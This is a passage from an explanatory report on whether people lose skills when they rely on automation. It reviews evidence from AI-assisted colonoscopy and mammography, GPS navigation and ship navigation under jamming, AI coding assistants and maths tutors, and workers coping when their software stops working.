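Other specialties have even less evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

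### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Many studies cited in this debate measure automation bias instead. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined breast scans without AI and again with it six weeks later. For cancers the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers also looked at these scans slightly less closely when they used AI.

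The experiment shows how much harm a wrong answer from the AI can do while readers are using it, a problem a hospital could have on the day it installs the software. It provides no evidence that the readers had lost any skill, because the 71 percent was their unaided score and nobody tested them without AI afterwards.

There is little comparable research in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* notes that most studies of AI's benefits did not examine whether pathologists keep their independent judgement when the AI is wrong.

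### How many colonoscopies a test needs

A hospital that wants to know whether its endoscopists are losing skill could compare their unaided detection rates in two periods. It would need a surprisingly large number of procedures. Suppose the true rate falls from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and the hospital wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a test at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula for the number of procedures in each period is

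n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Putting in the numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06²
= 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036
≈ 820

Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 procedures in each period, because the difference is squared.

The Norwegian trial also appears too small by this formula. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30 to 35 percent, but the formula gives about 1,370.

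The test is almost useless for a single endoscopist. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 colonoscopies in the first period, and with only that many in each period, the chance of detecting a fall of this size would be about 10 percent. At that pace, one endoscopist would need about five years to reach 820 colonoscopies, and another five for the comparison.

Hospitals that use AI for most patients have a further difficulty in measuring a decline, because only procedures done without AI count. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has about 155 endoscopy units, which perform some 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Its detection rate is around 50 percent, and detecting a six-point fall from that rate takes about 1,080 procedures per period. The table assumes that VA endoscopists work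 without AI in one of every ten procedures.

| Who the test covers | Unaided colonoscopies a year | Time to collect one period's procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One endoscopist at the Polish pace | About 170 | 5 years |
| One average VA unit | About 155 | 7 years |
| All VA units together | 24,000 | 16 days |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that every procedure is independent and that the mix of patients stays the same. A national health system could still monitor unaided detection quite easily, but a single hospital would struggle to do so and could not identify which of its endoscopists needed help. Recorded videos with known adenomas would be a more efficient test for individuals, because every video would count towards the score, whereas about three-quarters of the Polish colonoscopies found no adenoma.

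### Weighing the loss against the gain

Most studies find that endoscopists detect more adenomas when they use AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. AI also reduced the share of adenomas that endoscopists missed from 35.3 to 16.1 percent.

If earlier use of AI had weakened the comparison groups, as has been suggested, that could explain part of this gain, but it explains the results of the VA's own study less well. That study randomised whole hospitals, and the rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent in the 42 that received AI while falling from 51.8 to 51.1 percent in the 97 that did not. The difference between the changes was 4.9 points, even though endoscopists in the second group had no AI from the programme to become dependent on.

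If we use this gain and take the Polish loss at face value, a hospital benefits overall when the AI is on for more than about 55 percent of its colonoscopies. If the software is off 1 percent of the time, the average gain is 4.8 points. Outages would therefore have to be long or frequent before lost skill outweighed the benefit. Most colonoscopies can also wait a day or two while someone repairs the software, whereas a pilot who loses the autopilot can't postpone flying the plane.

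The importance of the extra adenomas is less clear. The VA study found no significant difference in cancer detection, and *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit where endoscopists already had high detection rates. A more encouraging conference study, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, found that 0.11 percent of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. Other improvements in care over the same years could explain some of that difference.

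Some doctors expect the old skill to stop mattering eventually. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

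That can happen, but in Chehade's example the new technique became good enough to handle its own failures. An endoscopist's unaided skill will remain useful as long as the software misses some growths, because nothing on the screen will show that it has missed one.

### AI-free sessions and their cost

Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees periodically work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for endoscopists in general, and also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately and software makers to show how uncertain the AI is. The Polish researchers suggest testing techniques that make people think for themselves before they accept the AI's answer.

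None of these remedies has much evidence behind it. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in June 2026 that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now" (*Is AI ruining our skills?*).

The Polish study casts doubt on AI-free sessions as a way to maintain skill. After the software arrived, its endoscopists did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI, probably far more than most hospitals would accept as practice. If AI caused the decline in their unaided performance, this much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital had a similar mix of colonoscopies with and without AI and saw no decline. The radiologists' recovery suggests that a continuous break might work better than alternating days, but nobody has compared the two.

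A hospital could also set a minimum number of unaided cases, much as reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts, but these studies offer no basis for choosing the number. If AI raises the detection rate by five percentage points, endoscopists would find adenomas in about five fewer people for every 100 colonoscopies they did without it. Practice on recorded videos would avoid these missed adenomas, but it would not exercise the skill of steering the colonoscope.

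The case for unaided practice is probably stronger for trainees, who may never learn to spot adenomas themselves if AI does it from the start. An editorial on the VA study, quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warned that AI could hide a trainee's weakness until the AI is taken away. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later had better results, but they studied only six people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, names unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

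## Finding the way without satellite navigation

Most adults have to find their way somewhere every day, and many now rely partly on satellite navigation. A loss of skill could therefore affect whole populations, not just one profession. The best-known system is the American Global Positioning System (GPS). A receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite radio signals, and software in a phone or car turns that position into directions. Ships also depend on GPS and similar European, Russian and Chinese systems, and crews in several regions now often lose the signal.

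### Montreal drivers in a virtual maze

For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They questioned the drivers closely to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them find their way through two computer-generated mazes without aid.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. The drivers saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could remember where the path lay relative to the landmarks or memorise a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. Both methods worked until the researchers paired the paths differently. A path that had been on the left might now be on the right of its new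 partner, so drivers who had memorised "go left" chose wrongly, while those who knew where the path lay still chose correctly. This test had two rounds, each scored out of four.

In the other maze, the drivers collected objects from four of eight paths and then had to find the remaining four. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze from memory.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse in the first test round (correlation −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). Differences in GPS use account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation between drivers on these measures. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as the others.

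Habit may partly explain the difference. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that people who follow GPS instructions stop paying attention to their surroundings. Among the 17 drivers who used landmarks to solve the eight-path maze, the heavier GPS users noticed fewer landmarks but were not significantly worse on any other measure.

People with poor spatial memory might also use GPS more to begin with. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because lifetime GPS hours barely correlated with drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction (0.07). But those ratings were a poor guide to ability, since drivers who rated themselves higher tended to do worse in the second test round (−0.28). Someone with a weak spatial memory could therefore have come to rely on GPS without feeling like a bad navigator.

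### Thirteen people, three years later

Retesting the same people is a better way to find out whether GPS use comes before the decline. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and when they invited the drivers back about three years later, only 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more than those who had used it less. The correlation was −0.68 after adjustment for each driver's earlier score and GPS experience.

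That is a strong correlation, but a sample of 13 people is too small to estimate it precisely. The confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so GPS use could account for anything from 1 to 83 percent of the variation in how the drivers changed. The correlation was close to zero in the first test round (0.05) and weak in the two rounds combined (−0.15). The second round may differ because it also tests whether people learn from their mistakes in the first, or the difference may be due to chance. The maximum score is four, so one different choice changes a driver's score by a quarter of the scale.

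Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations between GPS habits and change over the three years, and seven were significant by their method. Chance alone would produce about one, so there may be a real effect. But their method was lenient for such a small group. It counted a correlation of −0.32 as significant, whereas a standard two-sided test with 13 people and two adjustments requires a magnitude of about 0.6. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects. If the true correlation were −0.2, roughly what the full group of 50 showed, a sample of 13 could pass the standard test only if chance made the correlation look three times as strong.

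A correlation also doesn't show how much skill anyone lost. It would be just as strong if the light users had improved and the heavy users had stayed the same. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) nevertheless treat the correlation as consistent with a decline of about 30 percent, and they use that figure to fit a model with a tipping point. Dahmani and Bohbot themselves caution against strong conclusions and call for a larger study.

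### What people learn while GPS guides them

In an earlier experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues decided how each person would navigate, which avoided the problem of who chooses to use GPS. Jarrett (2008) describes the experiment in *Don’t ditch your paper maps just yet*. Sixty-six people walked to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two of them used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and the other 21 walked each route alone after a researcher had led them along it.

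The GPS users stopped more often than the map users, walked further and more slowly, and drew less accurate sketches of the routes afterwards. The people who had been shown the way did best, as expected, since they had already walked it once. Ishikawa and colleagues thought that some of the GPS users' trouble came from unfamiliar technology and a screen too small to show both their position and the destination. Phones have improved much since 2008, so the delays may not recur today.

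The poorer sketches matter more for fallback, because someone whose phone dies halfway through a journey has to continue from what they have noticed so far. This out-of-the-loop problem can affect a good navigator on the first day with a new phone. The experiment provides no evidence that using GPS for years makes people worse at navigating.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies of this subject and pooled the results of 18:

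| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the surroundings, such as drawing a map | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way to a destination | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

Across the studies, people who used GPS more rated their own sense of direction as worse. Some of them may well have turned to GPS for that reason, which weakens Dahmani and Bohbot's argument about cause.

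Eight of the nine experiments on finding the way tested people while they were using GPS, so they provide little evidence about fallback capacity. GPS helped in six of those eight. Only one experiment tested people before and after a period of GPS use, which lasted three months. The GPS users did as well as the comparison group, but Miola and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as high. They gave the same rating to four other studies and rated 11 as moderate. Only Dahmani and Bohbot followed people for years, so the evidence of long-term decline in this literature comes from 13 drivers.

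There is better evidence that practice improves the skill. Trainee taxi drivers in London spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. In a 2011 study, Woollett and Maguire scanned trainees' brains before and after training. The back of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, had grown in those who qualified but not in those who failed or in people who had never trained. These results don't show that ordinary drivers lose anything by using GPS, and few ordinary drivers have practised nearly as much.

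### The US Navy and the sextant

Navigators at sea used to find their position from the sky. They used a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, noted the exact time, and used printed tables to work out a line on the chart that passed through the ship's position. Another star gave another line, and the ship was where the lines crossed.

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in 1998. GPS could place a ship within tens of metres, while even a good sextant reading might be off by a mile or more and took much longer to work out. In 2006 the Navy stopped teaching the subject altogether. It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought back basic lessons in 2015. The main reason was the fear that an enemy could jam or hack GPS, whereas a sextant doesn't rely on a signal.

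The Navy could test celestial navigation directly by giving an officer a sextant, a clock and navigation tables, then measuring how far the officer's calculated position was from the true one and how long the officer took. It does not appear to publish such results.

Merchant officers face a more definite requirement. International rules require them to show that they can fix a position by celestial navigation before they qualify, and the US Coast Guard examines candidates for ocean-going licences on the calculations. After that, an officer can renew the certificate every five years by showing 12 months of service at sea. Counting time at sea has the same weakness as counting a pilot's landings, because the officer could spend all 12 months following GPS.

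### Seven ships off Long Beach

Late in the evening of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach in California radioed the local traffic centre to report GPS outages. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reconstructs the incident, partly from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions to one another. One container ship's reported position jumped so far that its broadcasts briefly gave a speed of more than 100 knots. Another vessel broadcast nothing for nearly an hour.

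The likely cause was a GPS test at a sea range up the coast. The Coast Guard publishes the dates of such tests, but Haley and Goward think many crews may not have known about this one.

All the ships reached port safely. Haley and Goward do not say how the crews navigated, but the night was clear, so the crews could see lights on the shore and on other ships. They also had radar, which measures the distance and direction of the coast without GPS, and could still talk to the traffic centre by radio.

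This was a fairly easy test of fallback capacity, because all the trouble occurred within an hour and the worst jumps lasted only a few minutes. In fog, the crews would have lost sight of the lights and depended mainly on radar. AIS would have helped little, because it takes its positions from GPS and can fail at the same time. A sextant would not have helped much either, since an error of a mile is too large for ships passing close together in a traffic lane.

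Crews elsewhere face longer interference. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional techniques. Schuler (2026), in *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz*, reports that a marine insurer has advised against non-essential voyages through the strait, partly because of the interference. The retraining suggests that companies doubt their crews' skills, but it does not measure those skills.

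In October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised the whole maritime sector to plan for losing satellite navigation. According to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026), the Royal Institute of Navigation linked at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 to interference. That is a small number given that interference affects hundreds of vessels a day, so most crews seem to cope, at least in the conditions they have met so far.

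Spoofing is harder to cope with than jamming because the crew may not notice it. Jamming blocks the signal, and the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal, so the chart may show a believable but wrong position. A crew that trusts this position makes the same kind of error as a radiologist who follows wrong advice from AI. The Nautical Institute's *Take 10 #40* recommends checking every position by some other means.

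The institute also wants officers to be able to use the electronic chart without a satellite position. One method is dead reckoning, in which the officer works out where the ship is from its last known position, its speed and heading, and the time elapsed. Errors build up quickly. If the officer does not know about a two-knot current, the ship will be six nautical miles from the calculated position after three hours. An experienced officer can reduce the error by allowing for current and wind.

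### Skill without equipment

All these methods need equipment or something to observe. If those disappear, fallback capacity can vanish while people keep every skill they had.

Ships could once fix their positions with Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land. The European GNSS Agency's *Resilient Navigation in Demanding Maritime Environments* records that the US Coast Guard began dismantling its Loran-C system in 2010 because satellites had largely replaced it. Even a navigator who had used Loran-C for 20 years lost that fallback when the transmitters shut down, and retraining could not restore it. The UK government's *positioning navigation and timing overview* includes a plan to develop a proposal for a modern version, eLoran, but building such a network takes far longer than teaching someone to use it.

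In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia had to turn back to Helsinki because of GPS interference. Finnair then suspended the route for a month, explaining that every approach procedure at Tartu needed GPS, whereas most airports have an alternative. The pilots could presumably have flown an approach using radio equipment on the ground, but Tartu had no such approach. Flights resumed in June, after the airport had introduced a procedure that did not need GPS. In the NASA experiment, by contrast, the radio beacons worked, but most of the 747 pilots made errors navigating with them.

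Rules about backup equipment can leave out what the backup depends on. In *Navigation safety for UK seafarers*, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency states that a ship navigating mainly by electronic means must have a suitable backup, which may be electronic or paper. A second electronic chart is useful if the first one breaks, but if both take their position from the same satellites, jamming affects both at once, and the crew has to plot positions by hand on either one.

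A company that wants to know its fallback capacity therefore has to check its equipment as well as its people. Checking equipment is much easier than testing skill, because an inspector can see whether a ship has a sextant, current tables and charts for the voyage. Whichever is scarcer limits the capacity, since a sextant and an officer who can use it are each of little use without the other.

Yachting Monthly cites 2023 government research which estimated that a seven-day outage of satellite navigation would cost the UK maritime industry £1.5 billion. Port operations would account for £1.31 billion of this and shipping for only £183 million. Better navigation at sea would do little to reduce the port losses, because port systems also depend on satellite positions and timing.

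### Could a game test a whole population?

Nobody regularly tests how well the general public navigates without GPS. *SPACE*, a digital assessment tool described in 2026, is based partly on navigation research, but it is meant to detect changes in the brains of older adults.

Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game that researchers launched in 2016 to study dementia, shows that navigation can be tested on a mass scale. Players look at a map, then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. About four million people played it. In a later study, people who did well in the game tended to find their way better on real streets in London and Paris.

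One round of results cannot show a decline, but researchers could test people on the same levels every few years. Most people who were 25 in 2016 had learned to get around before they had maps on their phones, while many who are 25 in 2026 had them throughout their teens. If the younger group scored worse at the same age, never-skilling would be a plausible explanation. To look for atrophy, researchers would have to retest the same people and allow for ageing.

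The number of players needed is modest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of d standard deviations in the average score, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each round needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a change of 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small, this gives 15.68 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 players per round.

Player selection is a bigger problem. People who download a navigation game may enjoy navigating more than most, and the mix of players could change by more than 0.05 standard deviations from one round to the next. Researchers could invite a random sample instead, although many people would decline. Players may also get better at mobile games in general, which would raise their scores and hide a loss of navigation skill. Levels that require steering but no navigation would help separate gaming skill from navigation skill.

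Researchers would also need to record players' GPS use, preferably from their phones, since few people can remember how many hours they have used it over several years. Even then, a fall in scores could have other causes, such as children walking less on their own. The game also gives every player a map, so it would not show how many people have one when their phone stops working.

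## Programmers, students and accountants working without their tools

Generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, has taken over much of some people's work within a few years. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. If Claude failed or produced code with a subtle fault, the company would depend on its engineers' ability to understand code they had not written.

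Researchers can test programmers, students and accountants without their tools by switching off the software, so they don't need a simulator. They have mostly done this with learners, though. The best evidence on people already working in these fields comes from times when the software became unavailable for other reasons.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks to test whether help from AI gets in the way of learning. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program run several jobs at once, such as counting the seconds on screen while other functions work in the background.

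None of the programmers had used Trio before. All of them had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for the task. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about one to seven points on the 27-point scale. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time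 on the second task and nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed when AI-written code goes wrong. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what each one meant, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this difference explains why the gap was widest there.

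The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
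| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the people without AI. That is encouraging, but they chose to work that way. Someone who already half understands this kind of programming is more likely to ask a good question, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic does not claim that how people used the assistant caused the difference in scores. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for either explanations or code.

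Some programmers retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored no better on the quiz, so an employer who banned pasting would probably gain nothing.

The programmers earned a flat 150 dollars, were told to work as fast as they could, and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. People who had to maintain the code for years as part of a job might read it more carefully. On the other hand, the experiment might understate the effect of the AI agents that now write and test whole programs, because a chat assistant leaves more for the person to do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they did not test any.

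### Pupils with an open chatbot and a guided tutor

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics. Tsipursky (2026) describes the three groups in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. One practised in the ordinary way, one had a fairly unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, and one had an AI tutor designed to make pupils work on the problem. All three later sat an exam without AI.

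| Group | Practice score, compared with ordinary practice | Exam score without AI, compared with ordinary practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Suppose the pupils without AI got 40 percent of the practice problems right (an invented figure). The chatbot group would then have got 59 percent right and the tutor group 91 percent. A teacher who saw only these marks would have ranked the pupils without AI last, but on the exam they did better than the chatbot group and about as well as the tutor group.

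Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but without it they did no measurably better than pupils who had practised in the ordinary way. The result is often reported as good news, and it is better than a loss, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared with the tool.

The pupils scored 17 percent below the comparison group's mark, which is a smaller relative gap than the 17 points in the programming experiment. There, the programmers with AI scored 50 and those without it scored 67, a gap of about 25 percent.

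### Failing to learn and forgetting

Neither experiment could have detected skill atrophy. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and the pupils were in school to learn the material. Both experiments measured how much people learned over a short period, so a low score meant that they had learned less, which is a small-scale form of never-skilling.

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish losing a skill from never learning it. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on designing AI coding tools that help people learn, cites Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment as evidence of "erosion" of core abilities, a word Shen and Tamkin also use. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, counts at least three empirical studies of skill atrophy, two of them from AI companies. That discussion draws on Anthropic's work, although nobody in Anthropic's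 experiment was tested on a skill they used to have.

A programmer whose fault-finding skills are rusty should relearn them faster than somebody who never had them could learn them, which matters in practice because a company can't wait for a beginner to be trained during a failure.

Never-skilling also affects experienced programmers. More than half of the 52 programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience the people without AI scored higher on average. Programmers meet new libraries throughout their careers. If they let AI handle each new one, they may become responsible for more and more code they never understood. Their company's fallback capacity would then shrink even if they kept all their old skills.

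Employers are badly placed to notice if new workers aren't acquiring the skills that experienced workers have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI at work mostly show how people use the skills they already have, and contain much less about whether the next generation is learning them. A company whose programmers learned to code before 2022 could show no sign of a problem until they retire.

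*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes an experiment with almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group staff in which consultants with AI did better on data-science tasks than consultants without it. Shen and Tamkin add that the consultants lost these abilities when they lost access to the AI. The researchers who ran the experiment compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had no technical background, so they presumably ended up with roughly the skills they started with. That does no harm unless their employer comes to rely on them as data scientists.

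A company can also run short of skilled people by not hiring juniors to train. *Vibe Coding* cites payroll data in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025. It warns that organisations that stop hiring juniors today will have no senior developers in five to ten years. That would follow if hiring stopped, but a 20 percent fall leaves most of the supply in place, and AI may not have caused all of it. Some companies can make up for lost skill for a while by rehiring. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix its AI systems' mistakes. This works only as long as such engineers exist and want to come back.

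### Accountants who lost their software

The most detailed case of experienced office workers losing an automated system did not involve generative AI. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants at a Finnish IT-services company of almost 1,000 people. A fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the company.

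The accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Depreciation means spreading the cost of a machine over several years instead of counting it all in the year the company buys it. In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts may differ from the depreciation in its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference every year, or it grows and becomes hard to trace.

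From 2008, specialised software did this work. The accountants entered the price and a depreciation method, and the software produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also listed likely questions from the tax office with suggested answers, which one accountant remembered copying into her replies. The software could show explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them because it was never wrong; one told the researchers that "there was no danger because [it] worked."

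In 2015 the managers moved all accounting to a single system that had no such function, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Several experienced accountants found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report some kinds of depreciation. (The 2018 paper and Scientific American both report that the accountants had used the software for more than a decade, but the dates given here come from the fuller account and make it seven years.)

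The accountants made their worst mistake unknowingly. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between accounts and tax, and they had not realised that this step existed. They therefore could not ask for it in the new system, whose planners had dismissed it as a luxury. Months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the company's figures at all.

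The company had taken one precaution, which was to appoint an accountant as the software's "key user", who attended outside training and passed the knowledge on. It encouraged the other accountants to take outside courses but didn't require them to. One admitted that she often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software would handle any change in the law. The company never tested anyone's skills. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise with them.

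### How the accountants recovered

The accountants first tried to work out what the old software had done. They could still open old client records in it, and they copied its report forms into spreadsheets to reconstruct the calculations. They read the manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own instructions for difficult cases. The company ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory.

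For the hardest cases, the company had to hire consultants from the firm that made the old software. The consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports, which one accountant said saved the company from sanctions. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Much of the company's fallback capacity had in effect moved to its supplier. That was enough here because the supplier was still in business and willing to help, and because tax reports can be corrected later. If the software had disappeared because the supplier went bankrupt, the accountants would have lost the software and the supplier's help at the same time.

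Both causes of lost skill appeared in the same office. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had forgotten parts of it. Another had started with the software, so her case was largely never-skilling. The remedy was much the same for both, though the first accountant would be relearning parts of the work.

The case is good evidence that such a loss can go unnoticed for years, but it does not show how large the loss was. Nobody tested the accountants in 2008, in 2015 or afterwards, and the 2018 paper found only three people who had worked with both the old and the new system. The change would have been hard even for accountants in full practice, because it brought more manual work and a system that lacked the right functions. Finnish tax rules also change often, so some of the knowledge the accountants lacked in 2015 had not been needed in 2008.

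Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two feedback loops that explain why nobody intervened. The more the accountants relied on the software, the less attention they paid to the task. Their skills faded, so the task became harder to do by hand and the software became more attractive. The managers saw good results and had no reason to insist on training. The researchers warn that both loops go unnoticed as long as the software works.

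### Support workers during outages

Not everybody does worse when the AI stops. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Workers using it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it by testing how much traffic it could handle. The economists compared how long chats took during these outages with how long they had taken before the workers had AI.

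Chats during outages were shorter than before workers started using the assistant, whereas dependence on it should have made them longer. Workers who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster during outages than they had been at the start, but after three months they were faster even without it. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who often ignored them showed no gain during outages. The first group seems to have learned something lasting.

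This is the best evidence against the idea that AI always weakens unaided performance, but it has limits. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats during them may have been unusual. The estimates are also imprecise. They put the time saved at 15 to 25 percent during outages and 10 to 15 percent when the assistant was working, and learning alone is unlikely to explain the larger saving during outages. The economists could measure how long each chat lasted but not whether the worker had solved the customer's problem. Workers also decided how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been more eager to learn.

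*The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary by the US economics research organisation NBER, concludes that the outages suggest the assistant did not deskill the workforce. That seems right for beginners but is less certain for the most skilled workers, whose speed rose slightly and whose quality of work fell slightly while the assistant was running. The outage analysis grouped people by how closely they followed the suggestions, so everyone else's gains could have hidden a small loss among the most skilled.

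The support workers also kept doing the job themselves. On an ordinary day the assistant offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and workers adopted well under half of the suggestions they received. They immediately saw how the customer reacted. A pupil who copies a chatbot's answer gets no such feedback, and an accountant whose software fills in the whole form gets hardly any practice. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation for why the pupils and the support workers fared differently but notes that no study has tested it directly.

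### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 provided another natural test. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky followed Italian programmers' public work on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that losing ChatGPT made no significant difference overall to the quantity or quality of the programmers' work, but that the less experienced ones produced more and better work without it.

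The result would be surprising if programmers had come to depend on ChatGPT. But the tool had been public for only about five months, which is little time to lose a skill, and it was much weaker than the agents of 2026. Some programmers could also have avoided the ban. The result is better evidence that early ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down than of what would happen if programmers lost their AI today.

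The same comparison would be more informative now, because many programmers have used AI heavily for years. A long outage would still be hard to interpret, because programmers might hold meetings and wait for the tool to come back, which would lower their output no matter how skilled they were.

### A study that followed people for six months

Few researchers have followed the same people over time, but Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three rounds over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 percent. The researchers also set four mathematical problems. Accuracy was 95 percent on the easiest, 81 and 67 percent on the next two, and 48 percent on the hardest.

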